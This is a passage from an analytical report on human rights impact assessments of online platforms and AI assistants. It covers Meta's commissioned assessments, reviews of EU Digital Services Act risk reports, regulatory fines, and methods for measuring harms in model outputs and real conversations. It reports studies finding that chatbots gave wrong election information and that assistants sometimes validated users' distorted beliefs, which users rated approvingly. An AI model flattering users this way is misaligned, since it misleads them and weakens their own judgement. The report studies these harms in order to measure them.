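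Removal rates can't show what Meta's staff intended. Critics could reasonably say that a company that knowingly leaves a disparity in place has made a choice, even if it didn't originally intend the disparity. But BSR's distinction was useful in practice because it let the assessors call the unequal effect a harm without proving a motive. An assessor could treat harm B the same way.

Finally, BSR found that Meta lacked a measurement, much as an STPA analyst would. Meta did not record which groups hate speech targeted, so it could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the crisis. BSR recommended that Meta find a way to count attacks on Jews, Muslims, Arabs and other groups separately.

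### What happened to the recommendations?

Three sets of recommendations have a published count. One comes from a review of the Oversight Board's design that BSR carried out in 2019:

| Subject | Recommendations | Latest published count |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | 34 | 17 with good progress, 9 with partial progress, 5 undetermined, 3 not addressed |
| Philippines | 40 | 24 that Meta agreed to carry out, 7 that it agreed to in part, 9 under study |
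| Israel and Palestine | 21 | 16 "fully implemented", 1 in progress, 4 with no further action |

The Oversight Board review had the best timing of any of these assessments. BSR's *A Human Rights Review of the Facebook Oversight Board* explains that BSR worked on it while Facebook was still creating the Board, so the company could build in much of the advice. Rules are far easier to change before anyone depends on them. This slightly supports assessing AI products during design, although a model's behaviour is much harder to predict than a review body's rules.

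In a follow-up about a year later, BSR judged progress on its own recommendations at the Oversight Board's request, relying mainly on documents such as the Board's charter and rulebook. The Board had only just begun its work, so several answers depended on how it would operate in practice. It had not addressed three of the recommendations, including one for an advocate to help users present their cases. "Good progress" therefore means that suitable rules existed, and it is not evidence that users were getting fairer decisions.

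The Philippine figures count promises, and some of the 24 were for things Meta had already done. For three earlier assessments, of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia, Meta lists 87 recommendations in total and describes the areas where it took steps, but does not say how many recommendations it carried out.

The Israel and Palestine count looks best, with Meta (2025) reporting that it fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. But Meta's definition of "complete" allows for recommendations that it implemented only in part. Meta also notes in a footnote that it was already doing four of the 16 before the assessment and had previously counted them under "no further action". The assessment could therefore have prompted at most 12.

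One of the 12 is a substantial change. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. The system addresses a cause that BSR had identified, and outsiders can at least check that Meta announced it. Meta says it expects fewer errors as a result, but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

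Meta dropped the recommendation to count hate speech by the group it attacks, citing limited resources and other priorities. It also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons when it penalises them. There may be good reasons to spend the money elsewhere, and sorting hate speech by target is difficult in dozens of languages. But the count could have revealed new problems, and for harms visible only in aggregate, it may well have been more useful than Meta's fix to a problem assessors had already found.

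### Paying the assessor

Meta paid the assessors and might hire them again, so they had a reason to please it. BSR had editorial control over its Myanmar report, but it relied partly on information from Facebook and warned that its conclusions depended on the quality of that information. BSR later did assessments for Meta on Cambodia, the Oversight Board, and Israel and Palestine.

These cases don't prove that payment softened the findings. BSR's report on Israel and Palestine, which Meta paid for, said that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and right to non-discrimination. An assessor whom Meta had not hired might never have seen the internal data. Payment seems to have mattered less than Meta's control over what the assessors examined and what the public could read, most clearly in India.

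ARTICLE 19 wants companies to publish the terms on which they hire assessors, including who may review the report and who decides whether to release it. It also wants civil society groups that contribute to see all the findings, even those the company cannot make public. Neither measure would force a company to act. But if Meta had published its terms for India at the start, the people Foley Hoag interviewed would have known before agreeing to take part whether the assessors were free to investigate the alleged bias.

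## What do evaluations of platforms' systemic risk assessments show?

Meta could choose which of its human rights assessments to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely removes that choice for the biggest platforms and search engines, which must assess the risks of their services every year, undergo an independent audit, and publish both the assessment and the audit. Reviewers find that the reports have become easier to read, but outsiders still can't use them to judge how much harm a platform does. Regulators have started to punish poor assessments, though the first penalty concerned unsafe products, which are much easier to test for than a slight bias.

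The DSA is probably the largest attempt so far to make companies look for diffuse harms. Its list of systemic risks also includes serious harm to people's wellbeing. Companies must consider how their design and algorithms contribute to each risk. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, and consider how those measures might affect people's rights.

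Nineteen services published their first risk reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work together, drew on reports from 25 services, including Facebook, Booking.com and Wikipedia, for its second annual overview. Another round has just come out, but the evaluations discussed here cover earlier ones. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the new reports as long and often hard to understand, and their outlet has built a library that lets an AI assistant search them.

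### Who has read the reports?

*Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), reviews the first round of assessments. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (March 2026) follows five platforms over three years. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the campaign group Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compares two rounds of reports on elections and public debate. Its baseline includes Reich and Calabrese's first-round analysis, *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (2025).

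| Review | Sample | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| KGI | First reports and audits from 19 services | Attention to platform design, quality of metrics and methods, access to data |
| ECNL | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, 2023 to 2025 | ECNL's own recommendations, based on the DSA and human rights practice |
| *From First to Second Iteration* | Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X in both rounds, with LinkedIn added in the second | Attention to design, breadth of the analysis of public debate, measurable results, openness about staff and consultation |

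The three reviews reach similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent. ECNL's reading of the first round informed the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025), and KGI, ECNL and EPD all submitted evidence to the European Board. These organisations also want companies to disclose more, so they have a reason to emphasise what is missing. All three reviews evaluated documents, and none measured whether a platform became less harmful after an assessment.

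In the first round, most of the reports ECNL read had no separate section on fundamental rights. By the third, only YouTube's still lacked one, but the content had hardly improved. No report covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter, and none examined privacy in any depth, although these companies collect vast amounts of personal data. YouTube, for example, discussed third parties' access to data but not its own profiling of users for advertising.

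KGI mainly criticizes companies for writing about harmful posts and neglecting the design of their platforms. Snap spent seven pages on wellbeing without considering how features such as disappearing messages or recommending adults to minors might add to the risk. TikTok pointed to a tool that lets minors and parents limit daily screen time, but gave no evidence that it worked. Documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect on harmful use by minors.

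That last example is more worrying than a missing statistic because TikTok apparently had relevant evidence and left it out. Lawyers suing a company look for its most embarrassing documents, so the ones they find may not be typical. Still, KGI's *Measuring Risk I*, which compares Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with evidence from US lawsuits, identifies critical gaps between what the companies tell the public about risks and what they do about them.

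Consultation was also weak. ECNL reports that X consulted mostly governments and law enforcement authorities. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, but did not explain what it learned there. A company can list many meetings without showing that any objection changed a risk score or a product.

### Following one harm through the reports

The wrongful removal of lawful posts is a good example because companies already count some of it. One deleted joke is a small loss, but millions of deletions can narrow what people are able or willing to say.

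Facebook's 2025 report defines the risk to free expression quite well. The definition includes removing posts that break no rule, failing to remove posts that do, penalizing violations too harshly, the difficulty of balancing expression against safety, and mistakes caused by the limited language abilities of reviewers and automated classifiers. The last of these would cover a disparity like harm C, the election assistant's extra mistakes in minority languages.

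But Facebook wrote that these effects "can manifest", and ECNL objects that it didn't report whether they had, or how often. Instagram's report used nearly the same words, although the two services have different users and work differently. These passages identify kinds of mistake that could predictably occur on any platform that removes posts.

The companies publish some figures elsewhere, in the transparency reports that the DSA also requires. For the first half of 2025, ECNL found these:

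| | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about moderation decisions | 483,750 | More than 3 million |
| Decisions reversed, or content reinstated | 247,357 | About 1.3 million |
| Share of complaints that succeeded | 51% | 43% |

TikTok also claims that its automated moderation is more than 98 per cent accurate across all EU languages. ECNL finds the contrast with the 43 per cent figure striking, and criticises both companies for not discussing their reversal rates in their risk assessments.

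Both of TikTok's figures could be right, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose all of a platform's removals were automated and 2 per cent of them were mistakes. It would need to have removed at least 65 million posts to have 1.3 million mistakes to correct. If it had removed fewer, the two figures would contradict each other. If it had removed 100 million, it would have made 2 million mistakes, and users would have successfully appealed about two thirds of them.

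A real check would be more complicated, because ECNL doesn't know how many of the disputed posts the platforms had removed automatically. Instagram also points out that it may restore a post for reasons other than a mistake, such as a change in its rules, and that some mistaken removals are never reversed. These are fair points, but a company should address them in its risk assessment, ideally by having people recheck a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. ECNL also asks Instagram to estimate how many mistaken removals it never reversed.

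### An easy way to be 99 per cent accurate

X's "restricted reach" label limits how many people see a post. Authors appealed about 2 per cent of these labels between July 2024 and June 2025, and X overturned 1 per cent of the appealed labels. X concluded from this that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate.

For every million labelled posts, that means 20,000 appeals and 200 reversals. X's 99 per cent covers only the appeals, not the 980,000 posts whose authors didn't appeal. Some of those authors probably accepted the label. Others may have thought a smaller audience wasn't worth arguing about, which is a common response to a thin harm.

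A platform also scores higher on this measure when it rejects more appeals. YouTube would be 49 per cent accurate, TikTok 57 per cent, and a platform that rejected every appeal 100 per cent. YouTube's high reversal rate may partly reflect a better appeals process, so a regulator who compared platforms on this measure could give the best rating to the one least responsive to appeals.

### Scores before and after mitigation

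Most of the social media companies score a risk twice: once as it would be without any safeguards (the inherent risk) and again with their safeguards in place (the residual risk). For Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, the different methods behind these scores make platforms hard to compare. These are the ingredients of severity in four companies' 2024 reports:

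| Company | What severity includes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Google | How many people the harm reaches, how hard it is to put right | None given |
| Meta | How many people it reaches, the kind of harm, who suffers it | 5 |
| TikTok | How many people it reaches, whether it affects individuals or society, the kind of harm, who suffers it | 5 |
| X | Scale, scope and how far the harm can be put right | 5 |

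X's list of factors is the closest to human rights practice. TikTok's explicitly includes damage to society, which should help in assessing harm B, the assistant's slight political slant. Google's two factors omit the severity of the harm.

Even the word "tier" can mislead. X calls its most serious remaining risks Tier 1, while on Meta's scale a higher tier means more risk. Meta gave these scores in 2024:

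| Risk | Facebook, before and after | Instagram, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Illegal hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Breaches of intellectual property | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Facebook gives child sexual abuse material and pirated films the same risk score after mitigation. That could be right if its controls make child sexual abuse material extremely rare. But Watolla notes that Facebook doesn't give separate scores for severity and probability here, so readers can't tell whether that is the reason.

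These scores also depend on the harm from wrongful removals. A platform can reduce hate speech by removing more doubtful posts, but some of those posts will be lawful. Part of the fall from 4 to 2 would then come from restricting free expression. The DSA requires companies to consider such side effects. ECNL found that companies increasingly acknowledge them, but none of the reports it read analysed them rigorously.

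TikTok's 2025 report rates the residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium". This single score covers every right, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the risk to privacy is higher or lower than the risk to free expression. TikTok lists the five rights it considers most relevant but doesn't explain how it chose them or how badly its service affects each. X publishes its formula for risk but not the thresholds between risk tiers.

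An outsider therefore can't check these scores. To check a score for wrongful removals, they would need at least an error rate from a random sample, separate rates for each language, the number of removals and the threshold between "medium" and "high". A company could publish all of that without naming any user or revealing details of its detection methods that spammers might exploit.

### Bad actors and slanted feeds

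Companies' reports on elections deal mainly with people who misuse a platform: those who spread disinformation, run fake accounts or work for foreign governments. *From First to Second Iteration* finds little change between the two rounds. The companies mention the systems that decide what users see, but rarely examine them as a cause of harm. It rates each company from "very weak" to "very strong":

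| Benchmark | Meta | Google | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines its own design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Takes a broad view of public debate | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Gives results that outsiders can assess | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Explains staffing and consultation | Weak | Limited | Limited |

"Limited" is the middle rating. The method section lists sensible questions for each benchmark, such as whether a company publishes baseline figures, but doesn't define the difference between "weak" and "limited". ECNL criticises X's tiers for the same fault. The written comments are more useful than the ratings. They show, for instance, that LinkedIn asked whether its design might make harm worse but largely concluded that its professional character protected it.

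The focus on misuse makes harm B very hard to find. Ordinary training produced the election assistant's slant, without any bad actor. A company that looks for hostile accounts could fail to ever compare how its own system treats two parties.

Before Romania's presidential election in November 2024, TikTok's 2023 risk assessment had made election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. An experiment by the campaign group Global Witness then found that TikTok's main feed significantly favoured Călin Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Romania's constitutional court annulled the result after allegations of cyberattacks and influence operations, according to the digital rights group EFF.

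The experiment measured the treatment of two candidates across many recommendations, which is close to harm B, but it could not explain the difference. Hostile accounts might have manipulated the feed, or Georgescu's videos might have attracted more interest. TikTok reported breaking up several small covert networks. But a lopsided feed matters to voters and candidates even without manipulation, and a company can start measuring the imbalance before it knows the cause.

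In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's recommendations and its rules on political advertising, including whether TikTok took account of regional and linguistic features of national elections (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). The investigation was still open when the Commission accepted TikTok's separate commitments on advertising transparency (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* considers the Romanian vote alongside later ones in Germany and Poland, and calls the overall picture sobering.

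Changes from one year's report to the next may also have little to do with risk. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes how US companies including LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments, in LinkedIn's case on health misinformation and civic integrity. TikTok disclosed more about elections and fact-checking, and Digital Watch suggests the likely reason is legal pressure in both the EU and the US. Without consistent measurement from year to year, readers can't tell whether the platform has changed or its lawyers have changed their view of what it should disclose.

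### Nobody has agreed on a method

The companies can reasonably argue that regulators have not told them how to measure these risks. KGI found little uniformity in the first round of assessments and blamed the lack of formal guidance from the Commission. The rules that auditors follow do not recommend any definitions, methods or datasets. KGI also doubts that platforms could establish comparable measures on their own. It recommends surveying users and using results from the experiments that companies already run when they change a product.

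The European Board's second annual overview, published on 1 July 2026, describes the risks and safeguards that companies and outside groups have reported, but it does not call any safeguard a best practice or even a good one. It also warns against treating it as guidance. It reprints Facebook's definition of the risk to free expression as an example, without mentioning that the definition comes with no figures.

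Watolla makes three main criticisms of the first overview. Readers can't trace most claims to a source. The Board was supposed to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks, but it followed the DSA's list and didn't compare the risks by frequency or severity. It also catalogued safeguards without considering whether they work. The second overview groups many safeguards by type of service and lists many sources, but it still attributes many claims to "some CSOs" (civil society organisations).

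The Board writes in its first overview that the overview does *not* cover risks that have already materialised. It repeats this in the second overview, next to a reminder that a risk of harm differs from actual harm. Watolla seems to have misread the Board on this point, writing that the first overview covers only risks that have materialised. The real gap is therefore the one ECNL found in Facebook's report, which contained plenty about what might happen but very little about what had happened.

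The Board has a good reason to be careful about public debate. It warns that this category of risk isn't a "catch-all", and that people in a democracy have to tolerate lawful opinions they dislike. A regulator who told platforms how much attention each party should get would be settling a contested question for everyone. But this argument doesn't apply to harm C, because requiring a company to publish its error rate in every language would not commit a regulator to any political view.

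The Board's overview, taken as a rough guide, suggests that this system detects the election assistant's three harms unevenly. Companies and outside groups both identified the mass spread of wrong voter registration dates, which is a version of harm A. Civil society groups observed weak moderation in languages other than English, which resembles harm C. Harm B is the hardest to find in the overview, which mentions that people may lose access to a range of opinions but attributes this to excessive moderation or to abuse that drives people away. An assistant can lean towards one party without either of these causes.

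### What regulators have punished

The Commission's first decision under these rules on risk assessment was against Temu, an online marketplace. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment:

- It relied on general information about online shopping and not on evidence about Temu.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
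- It did not properly assess how recommendations and paid influencers might spread those products further.

The Commission compared Temu's own estimate of risk with test results that Temu had not supplied. An independent organisation bought products from the site and tested them. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. ECNL and the other reviewers could not make this kind of comparison.

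Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that Temu disagreed with the decision and describes the fine as the largest under the DSA at that point. In October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the problems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to test whether its safeguards reduce the risk, which is more than most of the reports in these reviews offer. Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* set out the provisional view that Temu's existing safeguards were ineffective as well.

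On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity or probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). There were millions of these advertisements, and users saw them billions of times. The Commission also believes that Meta identified the risk but that the risk stayed largely the same through four annual reports. Meta can still contest this. If the finding stands, it will be a clear case of a company recording the same risk each year without reducing it.

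Both cases involve harms with identifiable victims, such as a child with a dangerous toy or a person who loses their savings. They resemble harm A, and a shopper or an investigator can find examples one at a time. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (November 2026) reports a case closer to a diffuse harm, because it concerns what a feed does to people over many videos. The Temu decision could still be useful for harms B and C. If a company must base its assessment on evidence about its own service, an assistant's developer could hardly rely on a general statement that language models may be biased.

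### ChatGPT has to write one too

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including the risk assessment, so it doesn't have to publish one yet. An AI assistant can therefore come under these rules in its own right if it searches the web and has enough users in the EU.

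It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, and notes that they are only part of ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT often answers without searching. The designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions, but the Commission has previously designated only part of a service. For example, it designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages.

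The distinction could matter a great deal for the election harms. An assistant will often search the web when someone asks for a registration deadline, so harm A would probably fall within the assessment. It might describe a party from its training alone, so harm B would fall in the disputed part. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess anyway. They add that even if it doesn't, the assessment should examine how the model's training and its choice of sources affect the information people receive. That seems the better reading, since a user who gets a slanted answer has no reason to care whether the model searched the web.

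OpenAI already has some evidence to consider. Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, told the European Board that several chatbots had answered ordinary questions with wrong or invented information about candidates, voting procedures and eligibility. None of them consistently sent people to official sources. The passage the Board quotes establishes that harm A happens, but it gives no error rates and doesn't compare languages, so it doesn't show how often harm A happens or whether harm C does.

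Outsiders may be able to supply some of the missing information. Designation gives approved researchers who study systemic risks a right to request internal data from OpenAI, and lets others collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A researcher could request the figures needed to compare ChatGPT's election answers across languages and parties, and check them against what OpenAI writes in its first assessment.

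## How can rights harms be measured in a deployed model's behaviour?

Anyone who obtained ChatGPT's election answers would still have to turn them into evidence about people's rights. They could give a model the same task many times and count the harmful results, or run a classifier over real conversations. Repeated tests allow a fair comparison between languages or parties, while real conversations show how often a problem occurs. Both methods are needed to measure harm B, the election assistant's slight political slant, and harm C, its extra mistakes in minority languages.

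### Headlines about a false claim

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) turned scale, scope and likelihood into measurements of what a model writes. They chose headline writing as the task because newsrooms already use models for it and many people read only the headlines.

In one study, five models wrote headlines for 14 news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The articles came from outlets as different as Fox, the Guardian and the Haitian Times. The instruction to the models had 12 versions, some of which asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline or one in the style of a news agency.

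Raman and colleagues linked the headlines to two rights:

| | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Does the headline correct the claim openly, by implication or not at all? | Does it keep, amplify or reverse the slant of the original headline? |
| Likelihood | Share of headlines in each category | Share of headlines in each category |
| Scope | Do uncorrected headlines name Haitians, migrants or immigrants? | Do the models name these groups more or less often than the original headlines did? |

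Overall, 53.3 per cent of the headlines corrected the claim openly, 28.2 per cent did so by implication (for example, by calling it "debunked"), and 18.5 per cent left it uncorrected. The models differed quite a lot. The last column below multiplies the two before it:

| Model | Corrected openly | Not corrected | Uncorrected headlines that named the ethnic group | Share of all headlines that did both |
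|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

Of the models tested, Claude corrected the claim openly most often, but when it failed, it was also the most likely to name the ethnic group. Raman and colleagues do not give a cause. Claude may have corrected most of the headlines about Trump, leaving its failures largely among articles about the Haitian community itself, whose headlines would naturally mention Haitians. This is a guess, because the published results are broken down by model and not by article.

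The last column is a fairer comparison because a reader could see any of the headlines, not just the failures. By that measure, Claude did better than every model except GPT-4o. A model that no longer makes easy mistakes can look worse on a rate calculated only from its remaining mistakes.

The category of uncorrected headlines is also broader than its name suggests. One example is about a mayor in another Ohio town who was managing a growing Haitian population "amid Springfield controversy". It doesn't mention pets, and it's debatable whether it needed to correct anything. Raman and colleagues used keywords to label so many headlines, and the keyword labels matched their own labels about 79 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to separate Claude from LLaMA, but the one-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o in uncorrected headlines means very little.

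Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but anyone could repeat the test on the replacements.

### Measuring slant without a neutral standard

Raman and colleagues avoided having to define a neutral headline by comparing each new headline with the original headline of the same article. They worked like this:

1. They labelled headlines by features such as whether they called Trump's statement false, racist or rambling.
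2. They found the combination of features most typical of left-leaning coverage, and took the combination furthest from it as the right-leaning extreme.
3. They used a language model to convert headlines into lists of numbers, which placed every headline somewhere along a line between the two extremes.
4. They subtracted the original headline's position from the new one's.

A model that faithfully reproduced a newspaper's strong slant would therefore show no shift. The models significantly amplified the original slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and significantly reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini amplified the slant most often (5.8 per cent) and Claude least often (0.5 per cent), although Claude reversed it most often (0.8 per cent).

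This is a sensible way around the problem, but the scale has weaknesses. The right-leaning extreme is the opposite of the left-leaning one, so it may not resemble real right-leaning coverage. The paper also reports the same correlation, 0.759, between its two annotators as between the annotators and the computed scores, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The two rights can also conflict. In one example of a reversal, a local paper's headline described how Springfield's Haitians and other residents were responding to the debate, and the model's version called Trump's claims "unsubstantiated". This correction counted against the model's version under freedom of thought, but it was useful to readers, so it counts in that version's favour under access to information. Adding the two scores together would be a mistake because it would hide this conflict from an assessor.

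The bigger gap for harm B is that the 3.0 per cent figure combines headlines that became more left-leaning with headlines that became more right-leaning. Harm B always favours the same party, so measuring it requires averaging the changes with their plus and minus signs kept.

### Getting from a score to a right

Raman and colleagues left out of the metrics remediability, or how easily someone can put a harm right, because it depends on the organisation using the model. A false headline may never reach readers if an editor checks every one, but it does more damage on a site that publishes automatically. They later judged remediability to be limited for both rights because people often see a headline on social media and never see the correction.

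They then rated each right:

| | Scale | Scope | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High |

Oddly, an 18.5 per cent failure rate produced a medium likelihood rating, while slant shifts of 3.0 and 0.2 per cent contributed to a high one. This is probably because all five models named the ethnic group far more often than the original headlines did, by 58 to 69 percentage points. But the ratings have no stated thresholds, so another assessor could reach different ratings from the same numbers. The definition of scope also leaves out the number of readers, which is what scope usually means in human rights practice. An assessor of the election assistant would have to add it.

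Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern one English-language story and may not carry over to medicine or law. They consider this acceptable because a company should assess its own product in its own setting. That is fair, but 14 articles about a single event are a narrow base even for political news. Writing more headlines for the same articles would make the percentages look more precise without showing how the models handle any other story.

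### What developers have found in real conversations

A test can't show how often a harm occurs in practice. Two developers have published estimates from real use, but these cover distress, dependence and loss of autonomy, not elections.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how often an assistant risks weakening people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over important personal decisions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups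 of similar conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or emotional dependence in a given week. OpenAI gave percentages without numbers of people. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that its chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million weekly users, which gives the ChatGPT totals here:

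| Service | Sign | Rate | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Claude.ai | User severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 0.3% of conversations | 300,000 conversations a day |
| Claude.ai | Evidence that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |
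| Claude.ai | Evidence that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 conversations a day |
| ChatGPT | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| ChatGPT | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |

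The daily numbers are for an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, an example from Sharma and colleagues, and not for Claude. The two sets of rates aren't comparable, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of people. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07 per cent of users but only 0.01 per cent of messages, so a company could report a figure one-seventh as large by counting messages instead of users.

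The ChatGPT figures also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population have psychosis or are thinking about suicide, and they may talk to a chatbot about it. OpenAI comes closer to measuring its own effect by comparing responses before and after a model update. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65 per cent for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance.

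The published impact assessments lacked this kind of before-and-after figure, but it has limits. OpenAI defined what counted as unsatisfactory and published only the reduction, not the rates. Clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A better response also doesn't necessarily mean the user was better off a week later.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users' ratings were more often approving for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment than for the average conversation. People who ask an assistant to confirm that their partner is a narcissist may be pleased when it does. A developer who relied on user ratings to find this harm could conclude that the assistant was doing well, and might train the next model to behave this way more often.

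### Rare harms and imperfect classifiers

Small rates are very sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 500 in every million conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
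|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless | 999,500 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,450 |

The developer would report a rate of 0.145 per cent, almost three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the flagged conversations would be harmless. If the developer has measured both kinds of error on conversations that people have labelled, it can correct the estimate:

True rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

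Here the corrected rate is (0.00145 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which is about 0.0005, or 500 in a million. The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the false alarm rate were 0.14 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, nearly all of the apparent harm would disappear.

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" still counts as a success. Their filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the next stage, so the figure of 0.076 per cent is a rough estimate. Changes over time are easier to interpret if the classifier stays the same, but their cause can still be unclear. Among conversations with user feedback, the team found a rise in moderate and severe cases between late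 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the assistant, the users or the people giving feedback had changed.

### What chat logs leave out

People who don't use an assistant leave no conversations to classify. In the Claude.ai data, many of the assistant's doubtful claims were about what someone other than the user was thinking or feeling. That person may lose a relationship because of a conversation they never saw. The filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, reasonably, because an assistant shouldn't empower such users. But those conversations are the most likely to harm someone else, so a study of effects on non-users would need to include them.

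Differences between groups can also be missed in logs unless someone records the language of each conversation and compares the rates. OpenAI's post gives only overall figures. A slanted description of a party would be easy to miss too. The classification Sharma and colleagues used lists "biased information" only as an example of a moderate risk, and their main figures are for severe cases. The classifier would also have to recognise the slant in a single answer.

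Harms that appear after a conversation are the hardest to detect. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they saw regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it. They therefore consider their figures for actual harm a likely minimum.

Following people over time can fill part of this gap. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes how researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. The researchers couldn't have learned this from chat logs alone, because they also needed to ask people about their lives. It is less clear whether heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may spend more time with a chatbot.

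### Agents that act and remember

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so its answers may be the least important part of its behaviour. Suppose the election assistant can now fill in a registration form, remember a user's earlier conversations and ask another company's agent to book transport to the polling place. A tester who reads only the assistant's answers could miss a wrong address on the form, or that the assistant told the other company about the user's political preference.

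The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a membership organisation concerned with technology, privacy and free expression, recently held a discussion of these problems. In *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, Yang (2026) reports that ECNL's Marlena Wisniak argued that consent given at the start may not cover what an agent later does with the data. The people affected may also struggle to identify or document the harm, which makes it harder to get a remedy.

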